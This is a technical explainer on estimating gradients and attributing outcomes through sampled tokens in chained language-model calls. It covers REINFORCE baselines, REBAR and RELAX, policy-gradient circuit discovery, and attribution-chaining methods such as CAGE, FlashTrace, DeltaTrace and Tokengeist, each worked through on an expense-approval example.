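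GRADE's best run also moved much further from the reference model than the other methods did. Its divergence, which measures how much the token probabilities changed, was around 10 to 12, while REINFORCE's stayed near zero. Nel reads this as a sign that stable gradients permit larger updates. But the training objective subtracts 0.1 times the divergence from the reward. If the plotted divergence is on the same scale as the one in the objective, the penalty is about 1.0 to 1.2, several times GRADE's 0.146 advantage over REINFORCE in test reward. REINFORCE would then have done better on the objective that both methods were supposed to maximise.

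## Differentiating the expected outcome without relaxing anything

The *score-function estimator* gives an unbiased estimate of the gradient for the system that passes sampled tokens, whereas a relaxed surrogate gives the gradient of a system that passes mixtures from one call to the next. The estimator runs the chain unchanged, records the text and the outcome, and needs no derivative of anything that happens after the message. Call B can therefore be a closed model available only through a text API, and code, web searches or human reviewers can come between the calls. But estimates from single runs vary widely.

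### From the exact sum to an average over runs

The exact gradient at the boundary between two calls is $\sum_m \frac{dP(m)}{dz} V(m)$, which has far too many terms to compute. The derivative of a logarithm turns it into something that we can sample. Since $\frac{d \log P(m)}{dz} = \frac{1}{P(m)} \frac{dP(m)}{dz}$, we can write

$$\frac{dJ}{dz} = \sum_m P(m)\, V(m)\, \frac{d \log P(m)}{dz}.$$

Every term now has the weight $P(m)$, so the sum is an average over messages, and running call A draws messages with these probabilities. We don't need to know $V(m)$, because for a fixed message the outcome $r$ of one complete run equals $V(m)$ on average. Multiplying $r$ by the derivative of the log-probability, called the *score*, therefore gives an estimate with the correct average.

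*Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning* (Williams, 1992) named this method REINFORCE and applied it to networks whose units each draw a random output. After each trial, every unit receives the same number $r$ and changes its weights in proportion to $r$ times its own score. Williams proved that with a common learning rate, the average change follows the gradient of the expected outcome.

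Schulman and colleagues add that the probability of each message must be a continuous function of $z$, though the outcome may jump from one message to another. Softmax sampling meets this condition, but greedy decoding doesn't, because a token's probability jumps from 0 to 1 when its logit becomes the largest. Top-p sampling, which keeps only the most likely tokens up to a chosen total probability, violates the condition wherever a small change in a logit adds a token to the permitted set or removes one.

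In software, one multiplies the log-probability of the message by $r$, treats $r$ as a constant, and backpropagates. A single backward pass through call A then gives an estimate for every neuron and attention head. The method requires call A's weights, so it can't attribute an outcome to components inside a closed model.

### Which tokens to include

The log-probability of a message is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, each given the text before it. Schulman and colleagues prove that the terms to include for a given component are the log-probabilities of every sampled token it can influence without that influence passing through another sampled token.

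An attention head's output when call A is choosing its tenth token influences that token directly and the later tokens of the message through attention, so all of these count. The first nine tokens don't count, because call A has already sampled them. Call B's tokens don't count either, because the head affects them only through the sampled message, and $r$ already reflects that effect. For a component inside call B, only call B's tokens count.

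If the same model runs both calls, a weight influences the tokens of both. Williams handled repeated use by unfolding the network in time, copying it for each step and summing the copies' scores. Suppose each unit of a shared weight adds 1 to the logit of yes in call A and 0.5 to the logit of approval in call B. In a run that writes yes and ends in approval, the score is 0.4 from call A plus 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 from call B. The average over all runs is 0.2135, of which 0.15 comes through the message and 0.0635 through call B's own decision. Including only call A's tokens would miss 30% of the gradient.

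If the outcome is a smooth number that depends directly on the weight, such as the probability of approval rather than the decision itself, the estimate must also include the ordinary derivative of that number.

### The logit of yes, run by run

In the expense example, the score for the logit of yes is 1 − 0.6 = 0.4 when call A writes yes and −0.6 when it writes anything else. In the table, we assume for now that we know $V(m)$.

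| Message | $P(m)$ | Score | $V$ × score | $(V - 0.65)$ × score | $(V - 0.525)$ × score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| no | 0.3 | −0.6 | −0.12 | 0.27 | 0.195 |
| maybe | 0.1 | −0.6 | −0.30 | 0.09 | 0.015 |
| Mean | | 0 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Standard deviation | | | 0.262 | 0.079 | 0.049 |

The plain estimates average 0.15, the exact gradient, but the estimates from two of the three messages have the wrong sign. Subtracting a constant, called a *baseline*, from the outcome before multiplying by the score makes the estimates vary less. The natural choice here is the average outcome, 0.65. The mean estimate doesn't change because the scores average zero: 0.6 × 0.4 − 0.4 × 0.6 = 0. When a run writes no, the outcome is worse than average, and raising the logit of yes would make that message less likely, so the estimate is now positive.

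The average outcome is slightly worse than the best baseline. For a single number $z$, Schulman and colleagues give the best baseline as an average of the outcome weighted by the squared score. This baseline is 0.525 for the logit of yes and 0.393 for the logit of no, so no single baseline is best for every component.

A real run gives an approval or a rejection, so $r$ is 0 or 1, and call B's randomness adds variance. The standard deviation is then 0.322 without a baseline and 0.203 with 0.65 subtracted. We need 460 runs without the baseline, or 183 with it, to reduce the standard error to 0.015, a tenth of the gradient. If we knew $V(m)$, 28 runs would be enough.

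One way to estimate $V(m)$ more accurately is to run call B several times on the same message and average the outcomes. Another is to train a function that predicts the outcome from the message. *Credit Assignment Techniques in Stochastic Computation Graphs* (Weber, Heess and colleagues, 2019) calls this function a critic. An inaccurate critic can bias the gradient.

The neuron that got the wrong sign from straight-through has an exact gradient of 0.015. The score-function estimate is right on average, but with the baseline of 0.65, it takes about 385 runs for the standard error to fall to half the gradient. An estimate from 20 runs could easily have the wrong sign too, although in this case the standard error would show that the sign is uncertain.

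### Longer messages and more calls

Schulman and colleagues note that the variance of score-function estimates often grows linearly with the number of sampled variables. Suppose a component adds 1 to a single logit at each of 200 positions, with the same probabilities at each position as in the expense example. The squared score averages 0.24 per token. Scores at different positions are uncorrelated because each averages zero whatever text came before it, so the variance of their sum is 200 × 0.24 = 48.

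Now suppose that only one of the 200 tokens affects the decision. The gradient is still 0.15, but the other 199 tokens add noise. With an approval rate of 65% and the baseline subtracted, the outcome has a variance of about 0.23, so the estimate has a variance of about 48 × 0.23 ≈ 11. Reducing the standard error to 0.015 now takes roughly 48,500 runs, compared with 183 for the one-token message. If the component acts in three calls of this length, about three times as many runs are needed.

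Real text usually poses less of a problem than this, since language models are nearly certain of many tokens. When a token has probability 0.99, the squared score for its logit averages 0.0099. But one number still has to account for hundreds of choices. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this as an open research problem in training reasoning models, where a long completion gets a single final reward and it is hard to know which tokens were responsible.

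Baselines that change along the text can reduce noise. Weber and colleagues show that a token's baseline may depend on anything the token doesn't influence, including the prompt and all earlier tokens. For call B's decision, for example, the baseline could be 0.9 after yes and 0.2 after no. Ideally, we would know the expected outcome just before and just after every token. A token that leaves it unchanged would then contribute exactly zero, without noise. Estimating these values takes many more runs or a trained predictor.

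### Baselines from a group of runs

A simpler baseline comes from running the same prompt several times. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common method for training reasoning models, subtracts the group's mean outcome from each run's outcome and divides by the group's standard deviation:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_N)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_N)}.$$

This is convenient for training, but both steps distort an attribution score. The mean includes the run's own outcome, which multiplies the average estimate by $(N-1)/N$, so in a group of three it is two-thirds of its correct size. Using the mean of the *other* runs avoids this. Dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to prompts where the outcome is almost always the same, so the scores no longer measure changes in the expected outcome. A group in which every run has the same outcome gives no information.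 At an approval rate of 65%, this happens in 32% of groups of three and 12% of groups of five.

### Control variates: REBAR and RELAX

Unlike a baseline, a *control variate* can depend on the sampled message, as long as we add back whatever it removes on average. Suppose we guess that the approval probabilities are 0.8 after yes, 0.3 after no and 0.5 after maybe. We subtract the guess from $V(m)$, multiply the difference by the score, and add 0.108, the gradient we would get if the guesses were correct. The three estimates become 0.148, 0.168 and 0.108. Their expected value is still 0.15, but their standard deviation is only 0.017. A bad guess would increase the standard deviation without changing the expected value. Wang and Bui give the general rule that, with the best scaling, a control variate that has correlation $\rho$ with the original estimate leaves a fraction $1 - \rho^2$ of the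 variance, so a correlation of 0.9 leaves 19%.

For real messages, the amount to add back is again a sum over every possible text. Tucker, Mnih and colleagues (2017), in *REBAR*, get it from a Gumbel-softmax relaxation. Write $D$ for the sampled token and $u$ for the noisy totals that produced it, and let $\tilde{u}$ be a second set of totals, redrawn on the condition that the same token wins. With $f$ for the outcome and $c$ for a smooth stand-in, the estimate is

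$$\big(f(D) - c(\tilde{u})\big)\frac{d \log P(D)}{dz} + \frac{d\,c(u)}{dz} - \frac{d\,c(\tilde{u})}{dz}.$$

The three terms with $c$ cancel on average, so the estimate is unbiased whatever $c$ is. In REBAR, $c$ is a scaled version of call B's response to the soft token. The relaxation therefore affects only the variance of the estimate, which one can minimise by tuning the temperature. If call B responds strangely to mixtures, the estimates become noisier.

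Tucker and colleagues showed the difference on a toy problem: minimise the average of $(b - 0.45)^2$, where $b$ is a random variable equal to 0 or 1. The best solution always chooses 0. Training with the relaxed gradient settled on a random mixture of 0 and 1, while training with any of the unbiased estimators reached the best solution. In this easy case, lowering the temperature also brought the relaxation close enough to the best solution.

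REBAR lacks some of the score-function estimator's advantages for chained calls. It needs call B to be differentiable. With several layers of random variables, it also needs one pass through the network per layer. A language model draws each token after the previous one, so a 200-token message has 200 layers. Tucker and colleagues discuss variants that need less computation, but their experiments used networks with only a few random layers.

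Grathwohl, Choi and colleagues (2017), in *Backpropagation through the Void*, object that REBAR depends on "essentially undefined behavior", because it evaluates a discrete function on continuous inputs. In their method, RELAX, $c$ is a separate neural network trained to minimise the variance of the estimate. RELAX never differentiates $f$, so call B can again be a closed model. On a harder version of the toy problem, with a target of 0.499, RELAX did better than REBAR and REINFORCE. To use it for attribution, an analyst would first have to train the extra network on runs of the chain, and simply averaging over those runs might help as much.

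### A proposal for finding circuits through a chain of thought

Interpretability researchers look for *circuits*, small sets of connections inside a model that produce a behaviour. Their gradient-based methods normally work within a single pass through the model. *Circuit discovery through chain of thought using policy gradients*, a post on the Alignment Forum, proposes a way to extend these methods to behaviour that depends on sampled reasoning.

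The starting point is an existing method, edge attribution patching with integrated gradients. It compares a clean input $x$ with a corrupted input $x'$, which might be two nearly identical expense claims, one of which breaks a rule. Every connection, or edge, $j$ gets a weight $z_j$ between 0 and 1 that blends the values $v_j$ that it carries in the two cases:

$$z_j\, v_j(x) + (1 - z_j)\, v_j(x').$$

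When $z_j = 1$, the edge carries its normal value, and when $z_j = 0$, it carries its value from the corrupted input. A loss $D$ measures how far the altered model's behaviour is from the original's. The method moves all the weights together from 0 to 1 in $N$ equal steps, calculates the gradient of the loss with respect to each edge's weight at every step, and averages each edge's gradients over the steps. Edges with large averages are candidates for the circuit.

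When the behaviour includes a chain of thought, the loss becomes an average over the texts that the altered model $H_z$ might write. The post uses the score-function estimator to differentiate it:

$$\nabla_z L = \mathbb{E}\Big[D \cdot \sum_t \nabla_z \log H_z(x_t \mid x_{<t})\Big].$$

To get one estimate, the altered model draws a token, a corrupted version of that token goes into the corrupted text, and the model uses both texts to draw the next token. This continues to the end of the reasoning, where the loss is evaluated. The procedure needs many such texts at every step between 0 and 1. The weights can belong to neurons, attention heads or learned features as well as edges, and separate weights for each position would show when a component matters.

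The expense example shows why the path is useful. Suppose one edge adds 5 to the logit of yes for the clean claim and nothing for the corrupted one. Fully corrupting the edge lowers the probability of yes from 0.6 to 0.01 and the expected outcome from 0.65 to 0.281, a drop of 0.369. The gradient at $z = 1$ is 0.75, about twice that drop. Averaging the exact gradients at eleven evenly spaced points along the path gives 0.370.

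The post gives no rule for corrupting a token that the model has just produced, though a researcher can write a matching corrupted version of a prompt. The formula is also complete only if $D$ depends solely on the sampled text. If $D$ compares the two models' output probabilities, which change with $z$, the gradient also needs the direct term from Schulman and colleagues' theorem.

The post's author had not implemented the method, saying that the standard tools made this awkward. vLLM, a program for fast text generation, couldn't blend clean and corrupted inputs, and the author considered sampling with the Hugging Face library too slow.

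### A working version

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a very similar method, Integrated Policy Gradient, in *From Outcome to Representation*. They believe they are the first to use policy gradients for attribution in this field. Their method scores individual neurons or learned features instead of edges, and its path runs from zero to the component's normal value, so it needs no corrupted text. They used ten steps along the path, groups of three or five sampled solutions, and GRPO's formula for the outcome. Scoring Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct, a small mathematics model, took two hours on one GPU.

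They then switched off the top-ranked features. Accuracy on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, fell from 63.0% to 28.8%, compared with 59.8% when random features were switched off. The score on a test of general instructions fell from 12.1 to 10.8, a smaller drop than with random features, so the damage was fairly specific to reasoning. Strengthening the top-ranked neurons had a much weaker effect. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, rose from 82.4% to 84.6%, compared with 82.9% for random neurons.

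Li and colleagues report that the scores had high variance when they came from ten or fewer problems. Strengthening the neurons chosen from a single problem raised GSM8K accuracy only to 82.8%. Using fifty problems raised it to 83.5%, and using 500 gave no further improvement. They also got better results when a reward model graded each solution than when a rule marked it right or wrong. Graded outcomes can carry more information per run, but the attributions then explain the reward model's grade rather than the answer's correctness.

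The published formula departs from the exact gradient partly because it pairs the activation at each position with only the token drawn at that position. An activation can also influence later tokens through attention, and the formula omits those effects. Software that differentiates the log-probability of the whole text would include them.

The formula also uses texts sampled from the unmodified model at every point on the path, but Li and colleagues' proof that the scores add up to the total change in outcome requires fresh texts from the partly altered model. In the expense example, reusing the original messages with the baseline of 0.65 gives 0.75 at every point, so the average along the path is still twice the true drop. The method can still rank components usefully, as the ablation experiment shows, but one shouldn't read its scores as the size of an effect.

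### The butterfly-effect objection

A commenter on the Alignment Forum proposal found it plausible but worried that a gradient might be a poor approximation in a long chain of reasoning, where a tiny change early on can lead to a completely different text.

The author replied that if the system really is chaotic, there is no good way to estimate the expectation, and that the effects of neurons may be fairly orderly even if some estimates of them are chaotic. Earlier work had found policy gradients to be much less chaotic than derivatives taken along the path of a single run. The author added that resampling many runs with and without a neuron might be more accurate.

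The first reply is a larger concession than necessary, because averages can be easy to estimate even when chaos makes individual runs unpredictable. For a yes-or-no outcome, 10,000 independent runs give an estimate of the approval rate with a standard error of at most 0.005, however sensitive each run is to small changes.

The second reply agrees with Schulman and colleagues, who use the term "butterfly effect" for derivatives taken along a run's own path, which become very large when the outcome is a rough function of what came before. The score-function estimator never takes those derivatives, so the roughness of call B doesn't affect it. Its variance comes from the spread of the outcomes and the number of tokens.

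The objection is stronger against using a gradient to predict a *large* change. In the 200-token example, the score has a standard deviation of about 7, so changing the component by 0.14 shifts the log-probability of a typical message by about 1. This multiplies or divides the message's probability by nearly three. A gradient measured at one setting may therefore be a poor predictor of the effect of removing the component. Measuring the gradient at more points along the path to removal would help, but each point needs its own runs.

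Li and colleagues provide some evidence on longer texts. They zeroed random groups of neurons, noted which groups lowered accuracy most, and compared those neurons with the top 5% chosen by each attribution method. For Qwen2.5-Math, whose solutions averaged about 550 tokens, Integrated Policy Gradient, the outcome-based method, matched 30.5% of the neurons, while ordinary integrated gradients matched 9.1% and random choice 6.4%. For a DeepSeek model that wrote about 4,000 tokens per solution, the figures were 24.6%, 6.6% and 6.4%. Integrated Policy Gradient kept most of its advantage in texts seven times as long. But even for Qwen2.5-Math, it missed about 70% of the neurons in the comparison set, and that set was a rough estimate.

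### Whether sampled reasoning is differentiable

People who train reasoning models disagree about whether a chain of thought made of tokens counts as differentiable. Some point out that backpropagation can't pass through a sampled token, and conclude that only reasoning in continuous vectors is differentiable. Others reply that policy gradients give an unbiased estimate of the gradient of the expected outcome, so the two approaches differ only in efficiency.

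The outcome of one run jumps as the logits change, while the expected outcome is smooth. Differentiating the expected outcome is still much less efficient for attribution than backpropagating through a continuous chain, which gives a slope for every number passed between steps.

Models that reason continuously can still be trained without using those slopes. Koriagin, Aksenov and colleagues (2026), in *A Model with No Head and Many Thoughts*, trained models that reason in weighted mixtures of learned vectors and write ordinary tokens only for the final answer. They used a policy gradient, although they could have backpropagated through the mixtures. They recorded the noisy totals behind each mixture, treated them as a random choice with a known probability density, and increased the density of those that led to good answers. Their system also has a discrete stopping rule, which ends the reasoning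 when the mixture comes close enough to the embedding of a particular marker token. That threshold is another step function, so backpropagation would miss the effect of reasoning for one step more or less.

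## Chaining attributions along the tokens that were produced

The score-function estimator can need hundreds of runs to produce one reliable number. Treating the generated text as fixed takes much less computation. Each token's log-probability depends on the text before it, so an analyst can score how much each earlier token contributed to it. Multiplying these scores from token to token attributes the answer to parts of the prompt without differentiating the sampling step.

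### What one finished text allows

Once the text is fixed, nothing is random. If we feed the whole text back into the model, it computes every token's log-probability in one pass, and each log-probability is a smooth function of the embeddings before it. An analyst can differentiate a token's log-probability, measure how far it falls when an earlier sentence is deleted, or read the attention weights. These are all forms of logit-level attribution. *Jacobian Scopes* (Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues, 2026) presents a set of gradient-based methods that score the influence of earlier tokens on a chosen logit or on the whole distribution.

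Such methods go back only one step. When a model reasons before it answers, the answer depends most directly on the reasoning, so the reasoning receives most of the attribution. *Towards Long-Horizon Interpretability* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured this with Qwen3-8B, an open model with eight billion parameters. As the reasoning grew longer, its share of the attribution rose from about 80% to over 90%. When the model answered directly, the top tenth of prompt tokens by attribution included 26% of the tokens containing the evidence, but when it reasoned first, they included less than 10%. The exact figures mean little because they come from a single retrieval problem, but any long chain of reasoning is likely to have a similar effect.

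### Multiplying along every path

Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, extend one-step methods to the whole text with a framework called CAGE. They score each generated token against every token before it, both prompt and generated. They set negative scores to zero and divide the rest by their sum, so raw scores of 3, 1 and −2 become 0.75, 0.25 and 0. These values fill a matrix $A$, in which each generated token's row sums to 1.

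Suppose the expense claim is for a £480 dinner, and the model writes "excessive" and then "no". If we treat each word as one token, the rows might look like this:

| Generated word | From "£480" | From "dinner" | From "excessive" |
|---|---|---|---|
| excessive | 0.8 | 0.2 | – |
| no | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

The token "dinner" contributed 0.3 directly to "no", three times as much as the 0.1 from "£480". The remaining 0.6 came from "excessive", whose own influence was 0.8 from "£480" and 0.2 from "dinner". Adding these indirect paths gives 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.58 for "£480" and 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.42 for "dinner", which reverses their order.

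In a longer text, the entries of $A^2$ add up all paths with two links, those of $A^3$ all paths with three, and so on. The total influence is

$$A + A^2 + A^3 + \dots = A(I - A)^{-1},$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. The series ends because a token can depend only on earlier tokens. For each generated token, the shares of the prompt tokens again add up to 1. To explain an answer of several tokens, Walker and Ewetz add up their rows. Their experiments use sentences instead of tokens, which takes less computation.

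Scaling every row to sum to 1 removes information about how strongly a token depended on its context. Suppose "excessive" has probability 0.99 with the full prompt, 0.982 without "£480" and 0.988 without "dinner". The drops in log-probability are about 0.008 and 0.002, so the shares are again 0.8 and 0.2. Yet the model would have written "excessive" in at least 98 of 100 runs with either word missing. A share of 0.8 shows which word mattered more, even if the choice hardly depended on either.

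### Deletion tests on a fixed text

Walker and Ewetz tested CAGE on two sizes of Llama 3 and two of Qwen 3 with five one-step methods, each time comparing the chained scores with the sum of the direct ones. The first test used arithmetic word problems with irrelevant sentences inserted between the real ones. A real sentence counted as covered if its share of the attribution was between half and one and a half times what an equal split among the real sentences would give it. CAGE had better coverage in 17 of 20 comparisons, with an average gain of 40%. The largest gain was from 0.196 to 0.458.

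But this measure is easy to satisfy. In the paper's illustrated problem, every second sentence is irrelevant. If four real sentences alternated with three irrelevant ones, an equal split among the real sentences would give each 0.25, and any share from 0.125 to 0.375 would count. A method that scored all seven sentences equally would give each 0.143 and achieve perfect coverage without distinguishing the real ones from the irrelevant ones. CAGE tends to spread credit more widely than direct attribution does, which may explain part of its gain.

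The second kind of test deletes prompt sentences in order of their scores, replacing them with end-of-sequence tokens. After each deletion, it measures the probability of the original output. A good ranking makes this probability fall early, so a smaller area under the curve is better. A variant also penalises scores whose sizes don't match the drops in probability. CAGE did better in all 120 comparisons, across three datasets and four models. The average improvement was 11% on two datasets and 16% on the third, although some differences were as small as 0.184 against 0.185.

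Walker and Ewetz argue for discarding negative scores because they change sign from link to link and cancel useful information, and for scaling each row because unscaled scores can grow out of control. These constraints help some one-step methods much more than others. With Qwen3-8B and a one-step method that deletes sentences, removing both constraints worsened the deletion score from 0.186 to 0.214. For a method based on attention and gradients, removing both worsened the score only from 0.351 to 0.354, and removing just the row scaling improved it slightly, to 0.346.

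The deletion tests hold the generated text fixed. If we delete "£480", the test measures how likely the model still is to write "excessive, no". In a new run without "£480", the model might write "reasonable, yes", or it might write "too much, no". Either change would make the original words less likely, but only the first would change the decision. CAGE won every comparison, which is good evidence that it finds the parts of the prompt that made the wording likely. The tests don't measure whether deleting those parts would change the model's decision.

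### How far back to trace

Scoring every token against every earlier one becomes slow for long texts, because most methods handle one target token at a time. Pan and colleagues reduce this cost with FlashTrace. Inside a transformer, attention builds each token's internal vector partly from contributions sent by earlier tokens. FlashTrace scores a contribution $z$ to a vector $y$ by how much smaller $y$ would be without it:

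$$\max\big(0,\; \|y\|_1 - \|y - z\|_1\big),$$

where $\|y\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of the entries. For $y = (3, 1)$ and $z = (2, 0)$, the score is 4 − 2 = 2.

FlashTrace adds up the target tokens' vectors and scores contributions to the sum, rather than scoring each target token separately. Within one attention head, an earlier token contributes the same vector to every later token, and only the attention weight differs. FlashTrace can therefore add the weights first and process each vector once. For a target of 5,000 tokens, it took less than 20 seconds, compared with more than 38 minutes for Information Flow Routes (IFR), the fastest competing method. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that contributions with opposite meanings at different positions can partly cancel in the sum.

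The first pass scores prompt and reasoning tokens by their contribution to the answer. A second pass scores contributions to the reasoning, weighting each reasoning token by its score from the first pass, and FlashTrace adds the two results for the prompt. In the dinner example, the first pass would give "£480" 0.1 and the second would add 0.6 × 0.8, for the same total of 0.58 as CAGE. In longer reasoning, the second pass assigns some credit to earlier reasoning tokens. That credit reaches the prompt only if more passes follow, and Pan and colleagues normally stop after the second.

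In *Tracing the Evidence*, Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026) object that this misses evidence spread over many weak paths. They study models that read images as well as text, and sum over all paths with a formula much like CAGE's. In one of their examples, the image patch showing an officer's cap ranked 164th of 176 by direct attribution, 51st along the single strongest path and 2nd when they summed over all paths. Their method also scored better than FlashTrace and other methods in deletion tests, but it rescales image and text scores too, so the comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of the extra paths.

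The ablation in Pan and colleagues' paper gives little support for tracing further back. On MoreHopQA, whose questions require several facts, the deletion score (lower is better) was 0.127 with no pass through the reasoning, 0.128 with one and 0.133 with three. Pan and colleagues describe the first pass as a significant improvement, but only the variant of the score that penalises mismatched sizes improved, from 0.209 to 0.205. IFR scored 0.146 on the same questions, so FlashTrace's advantage there seems to come from treating the answer as a whole instead of one token at a time.

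The deletion test may be a poor way to detect the benefit. Its score covers the reasoning and the answer together, and the reasoning usually has far more tokens. If a word in the prompt led to an irrelevant remark in the reasoning, deleting that word would lower the score even if the answer didn't depend on the remark. A method that traces only what mattered to the answer could therefore do worse on the test for ignoring the word.

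Evidence recovery avoids this problem. In variable-tracking tasks, statements such as "X1 = 7" and "X2 = X1" lie scattered through a long text, and the model has to follow a value through the chain. Pan and colleagues measured how much of the relevant chain appeared among the top 10% of tokens, and FlashTrace did far better than IFR, which traces no further than the answer's direct influences. Liang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *DeltaTrace*, later tested both methods on the same kinds of task, with very different results:

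| Task | IFR, Pan and colleagues | FlashTrace, Pan and colleagues | IFR, Liang and colleagues | FlashTrace, Liang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two steps, three parallel chains | 13.6% | 69.8% | 81.2% | 72.4% |
| Four steps, one chain | 25.3% | 75.5% | 70.1% | 68.3% |

Liang and colleagues ranked only the tokens in the passage. The most likely explanation is that instructions and question words had filled the top of IFR's ranking in the earlier test. If so, direct attribution had already identified the right statements in the passage, and much of FlashTrace's apparent advantage came from assigning less credit to the rest of the prompt.

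### Words that count against the response

CAGE and FlashTrace discard negative contributions, so they can't show that a word in the prompt made the response less likely. DeltaTrace, from Liang and colleagues, keeps the sign of each contribution. It also replaces the token-by-token chain with a single backward pass that explains a measured difference between two runs.

Both runs contain the same stored response. One has the original prompt, and in the other, end-of-sequence tokens replace all the words to be explained. The response's log-probability differs between the two by some amount $\Delta F$, and DeltaTrace divides this amount among the replaced words. Scores from ordinary derivatives would not usually add up to $\Delta F$, so DeltaTrace uses the slope between the two measured points. If an operation inside the network takes input $a$ and gives output $h$, the slope is

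$$\frac{h_1 - h_0}{a_1 - a_0},$$

with 1 for the original run and 0 for the masked one.

Some operations multiply two quantities that both change. Suppose an attention weight rises from 0.2 to 0.6 while the value it multiplies rises from 1 to 3. The product rises from 0.2 to 1.8, a change of 1.6. DeltaTrace multiplies the change in each factor by the average of the other, which gives 0.4 × 2 = 0.8 for the weight and 2 × 0.4 = 0.8 for the value. Ordinary derivatives taken at 0.6 and 3 would give a total of 2.4. Because the shares add up to the actual change at every operation, the final scores for the prompt words add up to $\Delta F$. Words with positive scores supported the response, and words with negative scores opposed it.

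Liang and colleagues compared seven methods on 1,243 examples released by Pan and colleagues. With Qwen3-8B, DeltaTrace had the best deletion score on 10 of 13 tasks. On competition mathematics, it scored 0.232 and FlashTrace scored 0.349. On six tasks with facts hidden in a long text, DeltaTrace recovered 5.7 to 24.3 percentage points more of the evidence than FlashTrace. With Qwen3.5-9B, which combines attention with a recurrent memory, DeltaTrace had a better deletion score than FlashTrace on 9 of 13 tasks. The two methods took about the same time.

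Part of DeltaTrace's advantage in the deletion tests probably comes from its similarity to the test. It divides up the change in the whole response's log-probability between the full prompt and the masked one, and the test measures how that log-probability falls between the same two points. FlashTrace starts from the answer alone. The recovery results don't have this problem and are better evidence, though they don't all favour DeltaTrace. On 48 multi-step questions, DeltaTrace found every supporting fact in 85.4% of cases. IFR did equally well, and AttnLRP, another method without a second pass through the reasoning, reached 87.5%.

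Keeping the response fixed also forces a choice of what to explain. If the target is the whole response, every word counts, including remarks unrelated to the answer. If the target is only the answer, both runs contain the same reasoning, so the result leaves out any effect the prompt had by changing which reasoning the model wrote. CAGE's products are a compromise because they credit each reasoning token according to its share in the answer, but as the example with probability 0.99 shows, they don't measure how the reasoning would have changed.

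### Following a claim through a conversation

When a model works as an agent, the text often includes user messages, tool results and the model's own earlier replies. *Tokengeist* (Tang, Barke and Agarwal, 2026) traces claims through such conversations, treating each whole turn as one link in the chain. In its airline example, the model tells a customer that travel insurance will cover a full refund. A single attribution pass puts most weight on the previous turn, a tool result that confirms the cancellation but doesn't mention insurance. The claim goes back to an earlier reply about eligibility, which combined the customer's statement about their health with an insurance field in a booking record. The model had looked up that record with the customer's ID.

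Tokengeist finds such a path by repeating a one-step method. It scores the sentences in all earlier turns, gives each turn the score of its best sentence and selects the top three turns. If a selected turn comes from the user or the system prompt, the trace stops there. If the model wrote it, Tokengeist applies the same method to that turn. No model wrote the tool results, so Tokengeist follows a fixed link from each result to the turn that requested it. The trace can go back up to eight links. Of the links at each step, Tokengeist finally keeps only those that score at least 85% as high as the strongest.

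The fixed link carries the trace across a web search or database lookup, where a relaxed surrogate would stop. But the link records only which request led to which result. A database might return the same record for ten different requests, and the trace would look the same as if every character of the request had mattered.

Tang and colleagues built a benchmark of 3,970 claims in 685 conversations, with reference graphs showing the turns that each claim depends on. They tested four small open models. With averaged attention as the one-step method, a single pass found 11% to 38% of the original sources, depending on the model and dataset, while Tokengeist found 82% to 94%. A stricter score for correct links, which combines precision and recall, rose from 38.4 to 70.3 on one dataset and from 18.8 to 52.5 on the other, which has longer chains. Tokengeist's traces took three to four times as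 long as a single pass.

The fixed links alone didn't produce this gain. On the dataset with longer chains, adding them to a single pass raised the share of sources found by at most four percentage points, while repeated attribution added at least 33. Another control replaced attention with a measure of text similarity, which uses nothing from inside the model that does the attribution. On the same dataset, repeated tracing with this measure raised the share of sources found from 39.8% to 76.5%, although its score for correct links was only 14.7. A trace can therefore reach most of the right sources without any information about how the model processed them. Finding the correct links between them is harder, and attention did much better at this.

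GPT models produced the reference graphs, and people checked a sample and settled some disagreements. Tang and colleagues state that matching these graphs does not mean matching the model's internal causal graph. In the second dataset, GPT-4.1 wrote the conversations and smaller open models traced them. Because the attention comes from a model that read the text afterwards, it can show where the information probably came from, but not what happened inside GPT-4.1. When the open models traced conversations they had written themselves, repeated tracing still beat a single pass by a wide margin. None of the conversations involves several agents, where chaining has to cross from one model to another.

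### Credit without consequence

Like any logit-level attribution, these methods explain the choice of words but not its effect on the outcome. This matters even for a one-word message. Suppose call A in the expense example can also answer "yeah", and call B approves with probability 0.9 after either "yes" or "yeah". Call A answers "yes" with probability 0.4, "yeah" with 0.2, "no" with 0.3 and "maybe" with 0.1. The overall approval rate is still 0.65.

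In this run, call A writes "yeah". The claim begins with a friendly greeting and ends with the words "receipt attached". We can work out what call A would have done without each of them:

| Claim | P(yes) | P(yeah) | P(no) | P(maybe) | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.65 |
| Without the greeting | 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.65 |
| Without "receipt attached" | 0.36 | 0.18 | 0.345 | 0.115 | 0.6125 |

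Removing the greeting lowers the log-probability of "yeah" by 1.39, and removing "receipt attached" lowers it by 0.11. If these were the only two scores, scaling them to add up to 1 would give the greeting 93% of the credit and the receipt 7%. But the greeting has no effect on approvals, because it only moves probability from "yes" to "yeah". The receipt raises the approval rate by 3.75 percentage points.

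Continuing the chain into call B doesn't correct this. The greeting still receives 93% of whatever share of B's verdict goes to the word "yeah". Signed scores don't help either, because the greeting did make the word more likely. The ranking would even pass a deletion test, since deleting the greeting lowers the probability of "yeah" the most. Any test that measures the probability of the original words will miss the error.

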